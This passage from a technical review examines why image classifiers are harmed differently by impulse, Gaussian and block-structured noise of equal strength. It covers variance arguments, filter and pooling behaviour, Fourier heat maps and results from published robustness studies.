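The lower impulse figures are for mid-grey pixels, and the higher ones are for pixel values spread evenly over the range. The shot figures are the same in both cases before clipping, and clipping has little effect at these settings. Impulse noise has at least 1.5 times the energy of shot noise at every level, so the 13-point gap cannot be attributed to the shape of the noise. Gaussian noise, with standard deviations from 0.04 to 0.10, is also weaker than impulse noise at the lowest and highest levels.

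The order also changes with the training method. Yin and colleagues trained the same kind of network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. Cohen and Gilmore trained a smaller network with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture.

| Network | Gaussian | Shot | Speckle | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, normal training | not tested | 67.7% | 70.4% | 54.3% |
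| Yin and colleagues, AutoAugment | not tested | 78.3% | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Cohen and Gilmore, AugMix | 68.8% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 76.3% |

In both augmented networks, impulse noise did the least damage despite its greater energy. The study by Yin and colleagues gives stronger evidence that augmentation caused this, because the architecture stayed the same. AutoAugment raised accuracy by 31 points under impulse noise and by 11 under shot noise. Cohen and Gilmore's network also replaces ReLU with tanh, which flattens large values, so AugMix may not be the only cause of its result. On ImageNet-C, AutoAugment erased the ResNet-50's small gap between Gaussian and impulse noise, with scores of 58.0% and 58.3%. Since the weakness to impulse noise disappears with a change of training recipe, it is hard to regard as a general property of image classifiers.

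### Strength as an observer judges it

Strength can also mean the effect on a reference observer. Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as the reference. Because some corruptions are harder than others, they divide a classifier's errors under each corruption by AlexNet's errors under the same corruption. A ResNet-50 scores 80 under Gaussian noise and 83 under impulse noise, where AlexNet scores 100 on both, so the ResNet improves on AlexNet slightly less under impulse noise. We can't tell from these scores which noise causes more errors, because the division removes that difference.

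An experimenter could also use people to match the noises. Each noise would be adjusted until people find the pictures equally degraded, or until they misclassify equally many, and the network would then be tested. Sehwag and colleagues did something like this informally when they limited their settings to preserve visual quality. Two noises matched this way may have very different RMS changes, since a viewer at a normal distance tends to blend fine grain together but still sees large blotches.

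Such a test would show whether classifiers are more sensitive to coarse noise than people are, which is a different question. There is reason to expect some differences. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which people coped better than convolutional networks with Gaussian noise and blur, even after the networks had trained on those distortions. They also cite experiments in which people and networks made different patterns of errors. A physical measure such as RMS change is more useful for the narrower question of why coarse noise harms a network.

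### Two controls that would separate the causes

RMS change does not depend on whether the changes come in blocks, so a fair experiment must both match RMS change and vary the arrangement and size of the changes independently. One of the two controls below also includes small changes that come in blocks, a combination missing from the 2021 study.

| | Each pixel changes independently | Neighbouring pixels change together |
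|---|---|---|
| Small or moderate changes | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise with the spectrum of block noise |
| Large, sparse changes | shuffled block noise | block noise |

**Shuffled block noise** keeps the large changes and removes the blocks. The experimenter draws the mask for coarse dropout, scatters its pixels at random over the image, and blackens the pixels where they land. Shuffling the mask is better than shuffling the changes themselves. Blackening a white pixel changes it by −1, and if that change were moved to a dark pixel, the result would fall below zero and clipping would remove most of the change. With a shuffled mask, the number of blackened pixels stays exactly the same and the RMS change stays the same on average.

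Shuffled coarse dropout is pixel dropout at the same density, and shuffled coarse salt-and-pepper noise is ordinary salt-and-pepper noise. For dropout, the patch-size experiment by Malik and colleagues comes close to this control. Their ResNet-50 results suggest that grouping the changes can help or harm, depending on group size.

**Gaussian noise with a matched spectrum** keeps the spatial pattern and removes the extremes. Any pattern of changes can be written as a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies, and its power spectrum lists the energy of each wave. The recipe has four steps:

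1. Draw many samples of block noise, and average their power spectra.
2. Draw Gaussian noise independently for every pixel, and split it into waves.
3. Rescale each wave so that its average energy matches the block noise.
4. Add the waves together again, and add the result to the image.

The power spectrum determines how strongly pixels at any given distance vary together, so this noise has the same average correlation between adjacent pixels as the block noise. With blocks 14 pixels wide, that correlation is $13/14$, or about 0.93. This noise looks like soft blotches instead of squares.

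Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as coarse dropout has almost none of its extreme changes. Coarse dropout at 10% on a mid-grey picture changes a tenth of the pixels by −0.5, so the average change across all pixels is −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.15. In the matched Gaussian noise, a change of −0.5 is three standard deviations below the average, so only about 0.1% of pixels darken that much.

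If the matched noise did as much damage as the block noise, spatial pattern alone would be enough to explain the harm. If it did much less, the explanation would have to involve something the matched noise lacks. That could be large changes, but it could also be the blocks' sharp edges, which a power spectrum does not preserve, or the erasure of original pixels, since dropout erases them while Gaussian noise adds to them. The strength also needs to be matched for each image, not just on average, because a sparse block mask leaves some images untouched and changes others heavily.

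Yin and colleagues built noise of this type for another purpose, giving Gaussian noise the spectrum of the fog in CIFAR-10-C. A network they trained on this noise became worse at classifying foggy pictures. A network can evidently respond very differently to two disturbances with the same average spectrum.

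## A few large pixel changes compared with many small ones

Fine noise and sparse extreme noise can look very different even when they have the same L2 size. In theory, both should reduce a classifier's accuracy by about the same amount. The theory works well for sums over many pixels, but the filters in a network's first layer are often too small to meet the theory's conditions.

### Why the size of individual changes should not matter

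The theory starts from the variance formula that justifies matching noises by RMS change. Independent pixel changes with mean zero shift a filter's result by a random amount $R$ with variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, where $\sigma$ is the RMS change and the $w_i$ are the filter's weights.

Two kinds of noise can give $R$ the same variance but cause different error rates, because errors depend on how often $R$ is large. This difference mostly disappears when $R$ is a sum over many pixels. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms, none of which dominates, approximately follows a bell curve whatever the distribution of the terms. A linear classifier, for example, chooses between two categories by the sign of one weighted sum over the whole picture. If the clean sum is two standard deviations of $R$ away from zero, Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise both flip the answer about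 2.3% of the time.

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi extended this reasoning to deep networks whose decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes, is nearly flat close to the picture. They drew noise uniformly from an $\ell_p$ ball, the set of all changes $\delta$ with $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p} \le r$. Setting $p = \infty$ gives uniform noise, and $p = 2$ gives noise very close to Gaussian. They used $p = 1$ to model salt-and-pepper noise.

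For a linear classifier, their theorem implies that errors begin at a radius of $r \approx d^{1/p} D$, up to a constant, where $d$ is the number of values in the picture and $D$ is its Euclidean distance from the boundary. Noise of that radius changes a typical value by about $r/d^{1/p} \approx D$, so its L2 size is about $\sqrt{d}\,D$. Neither size depends on $p$, which is consistent with the variance argument.

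Franceschi and colleagues then tested VGG-19, an older convolutional network, on 200 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they searched for the radius at which 1.5% of random samples changed the network's classification. Their formula predicted this radius accurately for every $p$ they tried, using a constant they had fitted to a linear classifier of handwritten digits.

The agreement is impressive, but it covers a narrower range of noises than it seems to. In a picture with thousands of values, a uniform draw from the $p = 1$ ball is almost exactly Laplace noise, which changes every pixel. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the change divided by the square of the average squared change, grows as the noise concentrates its energy in rare, large changes. It is 1.8 for uniform noise, 3 for Gaussian noise and 6 for Laplace noise. On mid-grey pixels, salt-and-pepper noise has a kurtosis of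 one divided by its density, or 100 at a density of 1%.

Another of their experiments, closer to sparse noise, added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels. The total energy of the noise was the same for every picture, so in a picture with few white pixels it was concentrated in a few places. Across 30,000 ImageNet pictures, the amount of noise needed to cause errors stayed roughly between the predicted limits of $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}\,D$ and $2\sqrt{d}\,D$, except that some pictures with a lot of white required more noise than predicted. Concentrating the energy seems to have no dramatic effect on VGG-19, but a moderate effect is possible because the limits differ by a factor of four.

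### What isolated spikes do to small filters

Salt-and-pepper noise that affects 1% of the pixels in a mid-grey picture changes each of those pixels by 0.5. The RMS change is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.25} = 0.05$, the same as for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A 3-by-3 window has a 91% chance ($0.99^9$) of containing no changed pixel, and a 7-by-7 window has a 61% chance ($0.99^{49}$). In the remaining windows, at least one pixel has changed by ten times the Gaussian standard deviation.

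The 3-by-3 vertical-edge filter described earlier has columns with weights of +1, 0 and −1. Its results have a standard deviation of 0.12 ($0.05\sqrt{6}$) with either kind of noise. Gaussian noise produces a small false edge in almost every window. With salt-and-pepper noise, 94% of the results are exactly zero and nearly all the others are +0.5 or −0.5. Gaussian noise produces a false edge that strong in about one window in 22,000.

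The effect of a spike also depends on the filter's shape. A spot detector with a weight of 1 in the centre and −1/8 on each of the eight surrounding pixels has most of its weight in one place. A spike under its centre shifts the result by more than nine standard deviations, compared with four for the edge filter.

The positive and negative false edges cancel on average until ReLU removes the negative ones, leaving a positive average. On a plain grey area, the edge filter's average output after ReLU is 0.049 for the Gaussian noise and 0.015 for the spikes, so the Gaussian noise is worse by this measure.

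Most networks add a learned constant to a filter's result before ReLU, and this constant can easily reverse which kind of noise disturbs the layer more. With a constant of −0.3, only results above 0.3 get through. That happens in 0.7% of windows for Gaussian noise and 2.9% for the spikes, and the average output is about 20 times higher for the spikes. A constant of −0.6 would block almost all results from both kinds of noise.

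Max pooling over 2 by 2 blocks of results tends to preserve spikes. If a spike creates a false edge of 0.5, max pooling passes on the full 0.5, while average pooling reduces it to 0.25 or 0.125. Without the added constant, max pooling also raises the share of outputs with a false edge from 2.9% to nearly 8%. Near real edges, however, max pooling can remove false ones. A brightness step of 0.5 produces a filter result of 1.5, so max pooling discards a false 0.5 in the same block. Spikes should therefore do most of their harm in the plain parts of a picture.

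Summing over more pixels makes the two noises alike again. The figures in the table are for weights of equal magnitude, with the same 1% of mid-grey pixels changed by 0.5.

| Pixels in the sum | Sums with no changed pixel | Effect of one spike, in standard deviations of the sum | Kurtosis of the sum (Gaussian = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 10 | 100 |
| 9 (3-by-3 filter) | 91% | 3.3 | 13.8 |
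| 49 (7-by-7 filter) | 61% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 256 (16-by-16 patch) | 8% | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 50,176 (whole ImageNet picture) | 0% | 0.04 | 3.0 |

A ResNet for ImageNet begins with 7-by-7 filters, and a vision transformer typically begins with sums over 16-by-16 patches. By this argument, a transformer's first layer should respond in nearly the same way to 1% salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian noise of the same strength, while a network that begins with 3-by-3 filters should respond to them quite differently. Later layers of a convolutional network also sum over wide areas, but they sum the outputs of ReLU. If ReLU has already given the two noises different averages, as in the example, further summing will not remove the difference.

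### Evidence from random sparse noise

*Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) covers noises with nine values of $p$, including truly sparse noise at $p = 0$. For this noise, Siedel and colleagues set a random share of the picture's values to 0 or 1, as impulse noise does. They chose the range of strengths for each noise by hand, aiming for comparable losses in a normally trained network.

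On the small CIFAR pictures, the strongest noises with $p$ of 1 or more all have an L2 size of about 5. The strongest sparse noise, which replaces 12% of the values, has an L2 size of roughly 10 or 11. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding sizes are about 20 and 30 to 35. If the losses were comparable, sparse noise needed more energy than dense noise to do the same harm. It should have needed less if classifiers were especially vulnerable to large changes. The matching was approximate, so this is only a hint.

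The networks responded differently to the two kinds of noise, however. A network trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-category counterpart of CIFAR-10, misclassified 53.7% of pictures, averaged over all nine noises. Training with sparse noise of up to 3%, an L2 size of about 5, reduced this to 47.3%. Training with $p = 2$ noise of only half that size reduced it to 35.1%. Training with sparse noise evidently helped only to a limited extent against small changes everywhere, which would be surprising if the network responded only to the noise's total energy.

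### A search for the most damaging independent noise

*Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) trained a second network to generate noise that raises the classifier's loss as much as possible at a fixed L2 size, instead of comparing ready-made noises. This generator transforms Gaussian noise using filters that each cover a single pixel, so the noise at one pixel cannot depend on the noise at another. It is small, with four layers and 983 trainable parameters, and it produces ordinary Gaussian noise at the start of training.

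The target was a normally trained ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. For each picture, Rusak and colleagues drew a noise pattern and increased its strength until the network's answer was wrong. The median L2 size at that point was:

- 39.1 for uniform noise
- 39.0 for Gaussian noise
- 16.2 for the learned noise

The network withstood uniform or Gaussian noise up to an RMS of about 0.10, but learned noise only up to 0.04, which is about a sixth of the energy.

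The first two figures support the variance argument, since uniform noise has no large changes but was almost exactly as harmful as Gaussian noise. The third shows that two noises with equal L2 size can differ in harm, even when every pixel is independent. These figures do not establish that the generator discovered sparse extreme noise. Salt-and-pepper noise with an L2 size of 16.2 would change just 0.7% of the pixels in a mid-grey picture.

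Rusak and colleagues do not report that the learned noise was sparse. They plot a series of learned densities for the greyscale version of the noise and note that both the shape and the mean varied. But these densities come from a later stage, in which the researchers trained the classifier and the generator against each other with noise of L2 size 135, so they do not describe the noise that fooled the original network at 16.2.

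Colour is another possible explanation. A one-pixel filter combines the pixel's red, green and blue values, so the generator could have made all three change together. If a filter weights the three colours equally, independent changes give a variance proportional to $3\sigma^2$, while identical changes give $(3\sigma)^2 = 9\sigma^2$, three times as much at the same L2 size. For noise that averages zero, no other distribution of the energy among the colours gives a larger increase in a linear filter. By the variance argument, colour alone could reduce the required L2 size by a factor of at most $\sqrt{3}$, from 39.0 to 22.5.

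Sparse changes could explain the remaining difference between 22.5 and 16.2, but so could a nonzero mean, which would tint or brighten the whole picture. The zero-mean formula does not cover a tint, which counts as independent noise in this experiment even though it changes every pixel in the same direction.

Ordinary impulse noise can be used to test the sparse explanation, because it makes large changes but alters the three colours separately. Rusak and colleagues also tested several normally trained networks on the published ImageNet-C files, in which impulse and Gaussian noise are similar in strength.

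| Network | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11.4% | 7.7% | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.3% | 23.8% | 5.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.7% | 29.6% | 6.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 42.0% | 38.5% | 3.5 |

Impulse noise did more harm than Gaussian noise to all four networks. This makes a small real effect more plausible than it was from the 2.8-point gap that Yin and colleagues measured on uncompressed pictures alone. But the learned noise was 2.4 times as potent, and if large pixel changes had that much effect, the mildest impulse noise would do as much harm as Gaussian noise between the third and fourth levels. The gaps of four to six points look too small for that.

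The benchmark is an imperfect test because its impulse noise becomes less spiky as it gets stronger. On mid-grey pixels, the noise's kurtosis falls from 33 at the lowest level to 3.7 at the highest, close to the Gaussian value of 3. Sparser noise could still have a larger effect.

The colour calculation also applies to salt-and-pepper noise, which usually turns whole pixels black or white. On grey pixels, it changes all three colours equally. It can therefore cause up to three times as much variance in a brightness filter's output as impulse noise of the same density, although their RMS changes are equal. This may explain part of the loss that Athreya and Rosen found for a vision transformer under salt-and-pepper noise, which was larger than the RMS change seemed to explain.

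### Attacks that choose their pixels

The sparsest possible noise changes a single pixel. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) fooled AlexNet on 16% of ImageNet pictures by choosing one pixel in each and a new colour for it. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 22.6% to 35.2% of pictures, depending on the network. A one-pixel change has an L2 size of at most 1.7 ($\sqrt{3}$), far below the 39 required for random Gaussian noise to fool the ResNet-50.

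These results concern the most damaging pixel, not a typical one. Su and colleagues used an evolutionary search that began with 400 candidate changes and produced another 400 in each of up to 100 rounds, keeping those that most reduced the network's confidence in the right answer or raised it in a wrong one. A CIFAR-10 picture allows about 17 billion single-pixel changes (1,024 positions times 16.8 million colours). A successful search shows that at least one of them fools the network, but almost all the others could still be harmless.

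The advantage of chosen changes over random ones grows with the number of pixels changed, $k$. In a linear classifier, an attacker can pick the direction of every change so that all the effects add up, and the total grows in proportion to $k$. Random changes mostly cancel, so their total grows only as $\sqrt{k}$. For 500 pixels, about 1% of an ImageNet picture, chosen changes have 22 times the effect of random ones, even before the attacker looks for the most sensitive pixels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that when an attacker may change every value, a linear classifier can withstand random noise about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as chosen changes, where $d$ is the number of values. For an ImageNet picture, that factor is about 388.

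*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce, 2019) reports that sparse attacks on standard models succeed 50% to 70% of the time, but we can't infer from this how well those models classify images with salt-and-pepper noise. We may not even be able to infer much about other attacks. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), networks that are vulnerable to the usual attacks, which change many pixels slightly, may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

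In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) strongly changed one random pixel and tried again if the network still classified the picture correctly. A few attempts were often enough on low-resolution pictures, and sets of about 50 random pixels worked similarly on high-resolution ones. This attack looks much more relevant to random noise than attacks that don't pick their pixels at random, but the changed pixels could take values outside the valid brightness range, unlike those in salt-and-pepper noise. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan add that a small change was enough in many cases.

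A typical random pixel within the valid range is not that dangerous, or light impulse noise would make networks misclassify nearly every CIFAR-10 picture. The impulse noise in CIFAR-10-C alters about 30 to 200 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, but the normally trained network that Yin and colleagues tested still classified 54% of the pictures correctly.

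## Why blocks of noise survive averaging

The variance formula used so far assumes that each pixel changes independently. In block noise, neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, so their changes add up, whereas independent changes would mostly cancel. Similarly, Dutta, Tripp and Taylor (2018) point out in *Convolutional Neural Networks Regularized by Correlated Noise* that the brain could average out noise over many neurons if their noise were independent, but that correlations between neurons can prevent this.

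### What an average leaves of the noise

Take noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and average it over a window of $m$ by $m$ pixels. If every pixel changes independently, the window contains $m^2$ independent values, and the average has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{m}$$

Now suppose that the noise comes in blocks of $k$ by $k$ pixels, each with one random value. If the blocks line up with the window, it contains only $(m/k)^2$ independent values, and the average has a standard deviation of

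$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{(m/k)^2}} = \frac{\sigma k}{m}$$

After averaging, blocks $k$ pixels wide leave $k$ times as much noise as independent noise of the same L2 size. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 32-pixel window, independent noise leaves 0.003 and 8-pixel blocks leave 0.025 (or 0.023 if the blocks fall at random positions relative to the window). In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, averaging independent noise over 32 by 32 pixels left 0.0973% of its energy, close to the 0.0977% that the formula predicts.

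A 32-pixel window is a natural choice for a ResNet-50, which halves the width and height of its grids five times, from 224 to 7. Each cell of the last grid so corresponds to a 32-by-32 patch of the picture, though it also draws on pixels outside that patch. The network then averages the 49 cells. If all the earlier steps only averaged too, this last step would reduce both noises by another factor of seven and leave the eightfold ratio between them unchanged.

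Dropout noise darkens the picture on average, and averaging does not remove that shift. Block size affects only the variation around it. With 10% dropout on a mid-grey picture, this variation over a 32-pixel window is 0.005 for single pixels and 0.038 for 8-pixel blocks.

Coarse salt-and-pepper noise fits the argument less well, because imgaug draws a new value for every pixel inside a rectangle. On a mid-grey background, these values scatter evenly around the original brightness, so they cancel as fine noise does. On a white background, the rectangle averages to grey, so it survives averaging as a solid block would. Sehwag and colleagues found this noise among the most damaging, so either most of the harm came from light and dark areas or it had a cause other than survival under averaging.

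In *What's the relationship between CNNs and communication systems?*, Ge, Tu and colleagues (2020) enlarged the dots of salt-and-pepper noise into squares, triangles and rhombuses while keeping the ratio of signal to noise energy constant. All three shapes reduced accuracy more than the dots did. The evidence is limited because it comes from one collection of 3,670 flower photographs in five categories.

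### The same result in spatial frequencies

Noise that is independent at each pixel spreads its energy evenly over all spatial frequencies, whatever the size of the individual changes, because the power spectrum depends only on how pixels vary together. Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise with the same RMS change therefore have the same flat spectrum on a plain grey picture.

For noise in $k$-pixel blocks, the energy at a frequency of $f$ cycles per pixel, relative to independent noise with the same RMS change, is

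$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{\sin(\pi k f)}{\sin(\pi f)}\right)^2$$

in each of the two directions. At the lowest frequencies this approaches $k$, and multiplying the two directions gives $k^2$. Blocks of 8 pixels thus have 64 times the energy of independent noise there, or 8 times the amplitude, which is the averaging result again. About 82% of their energy belongs to waves more than 8 pixels long both horizontally and vertically. For independent noise the share is 6%.

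Natural images also have most of their energy at low frequencies, as Yin and colleagues show for CIFAR-10. A network can therefore smooth away much of the fine noise and lose little of the picture, but smoothing away 8-pixel blocks would also remove picture content of that size, which matters for classification. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on filtered pictures, removing low frequencies reduced accuracy much faster than removing high ones.

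### Whether a network averages

The derivation treats the network as one large average, which is only partly right. Kim and colleagues replaced the max pooling near the start of a ResNet-50 with average pooling and trained both versions on five small datasets. Average pooling raised test accuracy under Gaussian noise on all five, but the gains varied widely. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on photographs of aircraft, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on birds. Averaging therefore helps against fine noise, but it has no advantage over max pooling against a block that covers the whole pooling window, since both pass on the full change.

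Averaging explains vision transformers less well. If the first layer averaged each patch, doubling the patch width would cut the noise energy to a quarter. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of one transformer that differed in patch size. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 12.3 points with 8-pixel patches, 13.3 with 16-pixel patches and 15.4 with 32-pixel patches. These losses show no benefit from wider averaging, so the filters in the first layer are probably not plain averages. Kim and colleagues count large patches as an advantage because the 32-pixel model rose from 719th to 392nd place among their 1,174 models once they added noise, but a model that starts low has more places to gain.

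A network also combines pixels over a smaller region than its design suggests. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that pixels near the centre of the region have far more influence than those near its edge, because they reach the output by more paths. In a stack of 20 layers with 3-by-3 filters and equal weights, the full region is 41 pixels wide, but influence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels. Such a stack would reduce independent noise from $\sigma$ to about $\sigma/13$, instead of the $\sigma/41$ expected from an equal average over the full region. The effective region grows during training, so these figures do not apply directly to a trained network.

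ReLU is a more basic obstacle to averaging out noise, because it leaves a positive average that later averaging cannot remove. Judged by this average, fine noise does more harm than blocks. For the 3-by-3 edge filter on a plain grey area, the average is 0.098 under fine Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, but only 0.04 under noise in 8-pixel blocks with the same RMS change, because the filter's output is zero wherever it lies entirely inside a block.

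### Filters that cancel uniform changes

The edge filter gives zero inside a block because its weights sum to zero. Many early filters in trained networks resemble Gabor filters, which are small patterns of light and dark stripes. Their weights also tend to roughly cancel, so they respond to the borders of a block but not to its interior.

The table shows how strongly blocks of noise disturb three filters, compared with independent noise that has the same RMS change. The wide edge filter is the 3-by-3 edge filter enlarged eightfold.

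| Block width, in pixels | 3-by-3 edge filter | 24-by-24 edge filter | 32-by-32 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| 32 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 21.3 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 26.7 |

Coarser noise always disturbs the plain average more. Both edge filters are disturbed most by blocks of an intermediate size, because blocks much smaller than the filter partly cancel within it, and blocks much larger leave most filter positions in uniform areas. A network contains filters of many effective sizes, so the damage should be greatest at some intermediate block size, which depends on the sizes of the features the network relies on.

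This prediction also requires the network to tolerate very large blocks, which make whole areas lighter or darker. Normally trained networks tolerate uniform changes of brightness fairly well. The ResNet-50 that Yin and colleagues tested scored 69.8% on ImageNet-C's brightness corruption, only about 6 points below its score on clean pictures. But it did not tolerate all slowly varying changes, since reduced contrast lowered its accuracy to 44.5%, about as much as Gaussian noise did.

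Tsuzuku and Sato (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, support the prediction with a different argument. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so it can change a wave's strength but not its frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that for a stack of convolutions without nonlinear steps or downsampling, some single wave disturbs the output more than any other change of the same L2 size. The weights determine that wave's frequency, and on ImageNet they found the greatest sensitivity at middle frequencies. Blocks about half as wide as the wavelength put the most energy into a wave that runs straight across the picture, so a network most sensitive to 16-pixel waves should be especially vulnerable to 8-pixel blocks.

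### A checkerboard, a large square and scattered blocks

Averages and edge filters can rank the same patterns in opposite orders. All four patterns below have an RMS change of 0.1 on a 224-by-224-pixel picture. The 32-pixel windows line up with the 8-pixel blocks.

| Pattern | Change in a 32-by-32 average | RMS output of the 3-by-3 edge filter |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| 8-pixel blocks, lighter or darker by 0.1 at random | 0.025 | 0.20 |
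| Checkerboard of 8-pixel squares, alternately lighter and darker by 0.1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| One 112-pixel square, darker by 0.2 | 0.2 inside, 0 outside | 0.06 |

The checkerboard is made entirely of blocks, but averaging removes it because every window contains eight light squares and eight dark ones. Blocks survive averaging only if they are arranged irregularly enough to leave some windows with more of one shade than the other. The checkerboard still disturbs the edge filter more than the other patterns do, because there is a full step of 0.2 at every border. The large square passes through the average at full strength but barely affects the edge filter, while random blocks disturb both the average and the edge filter.

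Dutta and colleagues tested similar patterns on CIFAR-10, but used them to cover parts of the picture. Their baseline network correctly classified 75.5% of uncovered pictures, 46.8% of those covered by a checkerboard, and 40% to 41% of those with one half covered. A regular checkerboard also hides half the picture, so a single large block lowered accuracy somewhat more than smaller blocks covering the same area. This fits the averaging argument, but a large block can also lower accuracy by hiding the whole object.

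### Why square patches work in attacks

*Square Attack* (2019) offers another argument for blocks. The attack changes randomly placed squares of a picture and keeps a change only if it brings the network closer to an error. Suppose an attacker may change a fixed number of pixels, each by at most $\epsilon$, without knowing the weights $w_i$ of a filter in the first convolutional layer. The filter's output can then change by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, and reaching that limit generally requires changing every pixel under the filter. The best shape therefore fully covers the most filter positions, and the paper proves that this shape is a square, or as close to one as the number of pixels allows. For example, 64 pixels arranged as an 8-by-8 square fully cover 36 positions of a 3-by-3 filter, while a 4-by-16 rectangle covers 28 and isolated pixels cover none.

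Random blocks cover filters in the same way, which makes a large output change possible but not certain. The output change reaches its limit only when the sign of each input change matches the sign of its weight. In a uniform block, all the input changes have the same sign, so the output changes by only $\epsilon\,|\sum_i w_i|$. For the edge filter, this is zero, although the limit is $6\epsilon$.

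*Square Attack* also gives an argument about the whole network, based on the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. Where this slope is constant across a square $h$ pixels wide, changing all the square's pixels in the same direction moves the loss $h^2$ times as far as changing one pixel. Changing them in random directions moves it only about $h$ times as far, so the block has an advantage of about $h$, as in the averaging result. This holds for random blocks too, although they are as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

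*Prior Convictions* (2018) tested how far the slopes of neighbouring pixels agree in 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The test replaced the slopes within each square tile with their average, then measured the cosine similarity between the averaged and original slopes (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated). If the similarity is $c$ for tiles $k$ pixels wide, small random changes in blocks of that size typically move the loss $kc$ times as far as independent noise with the same RMS change. If neighbouring slopes were unrelated, $c$ would be about $1/k$ and blocks would have no advantage. Using tiles made attacks significantly more effective, which suggests that $c$ was above $1/k$ for the sizes used.

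Square Attack differs from random block noise in two ways. It tries many squares and discards those that don't help, whereas random noise includes the harmless ones. And when the attack limits only the largest change to any pixel, it can enlarge a square without exceeding the limit, whereas at a fixed RMS change, bigger blocks have to be fewer or fainter.

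## Which pattern size does the most damage

The filter calculations predict that noise does the most harm at some intermediate size, but they do not give that size, and they leave out most of what a trained network does. Several experiments have tested the prediction more directly by changing the spatial scale of a pattern while keeping its strength fixed.

### Fourier heat maps

The simplest pattern with a definite size is a single wave, which looks like parallel light and dark stripes that fade smoothly into each other. Yin and colleagues used such waves to make what they call a Fourier heat map of a network:

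1. Construct a wave with a chosen spatial frequency and direction, and with an L2 size of 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed strength $v$ and, at random, by +1 or −1. Add the result to a test picture, treating each colour channel separately.
3. Do the same for many test pictures, and record the share that the network misclassifies.
4. Colour one cell of a grid according to that error rate, and go on to the next wave.

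The broadest waves are at the centre of the map and the finest are at its edges. A cell's direction from the centre gives the direction in which the stripes alternate.

Yin and colleagues set the noise size $v$ to 4 for CIFAR-10, where they used 1,000 test pictures, and to 15.7 for ImageNet, where they used the whole validation set. These sizes apply to each colour channel, so the RMS changes are 0.125 ($4/32$) and 0.07 ($15.7/224$). On both datasets, the normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

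The most damaging waves of size 15.7 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to below 30%, although no pixel changed by more than about 0.1. At size 24, which is an RMS change of 0.107, some waves reduced it to below 10%. Independent Gaussian noise is much less harmful at this strength. In the experiment by Rusak and colleagues, a ResNet-50 failed on half of the pictures when the noise had an RMS of about 0.10. A single wave has no extreme values or sharp edges and erases no pixels, so spatial pattern alone can evidently do severe damage. However, these were the worst of thousands of waves, and most random noise mixes more and less harmful ones.

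At size 40, the ImageNet error rate was at least 95% in a large area around the centre of the map. This suggests that the finest waves are not the most harmful on ImageNet. The very lowest frequencies do little harm at moderate strength, so the most harmful waves should be somewhere in between.

Block noise can be placed roughly on this map. At any block width, about 82% of the noise's energy is in waves longer than one block in both directions. For imgaug's default blocks, those waves have fewer than 3 to 8 cycles across a 224-pixel picture, which puts them near the centre of the map, where a normally trained network is most tolerant. For 4-pixel blocks, the range extends to 56 cycles. This fits the patch-removal experiment by Malik and colleagues, in which 4-pixel patches harmed a ResNet-50 far more than 16-pixel patches did. If Sehwag and colleagues used the default blocks, block size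 is also unlikely to explain the damage the noise did in their work.

### How training changes the worst size

Yin and colleagues also tested noise limited to part of the frequency range. For each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture, they drew Gaussian noise, kept only the frequencies in a square centred on either the lowest or the highest frequency, and rescaled the result to an L2 norm of 8. This is strong noise, with an RMS change of 0.25. They compared a normally trained network with one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained on adversarial perturbations.

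The narrowest low-frequency noise used a 3 by 3 square of frequencies. It has at most one cycle across the picture in each direction, so its light and dark areas are about half as wide as the picture. On this noise, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two networks. On high-frequency noise, those two did far better than the normally trained network.

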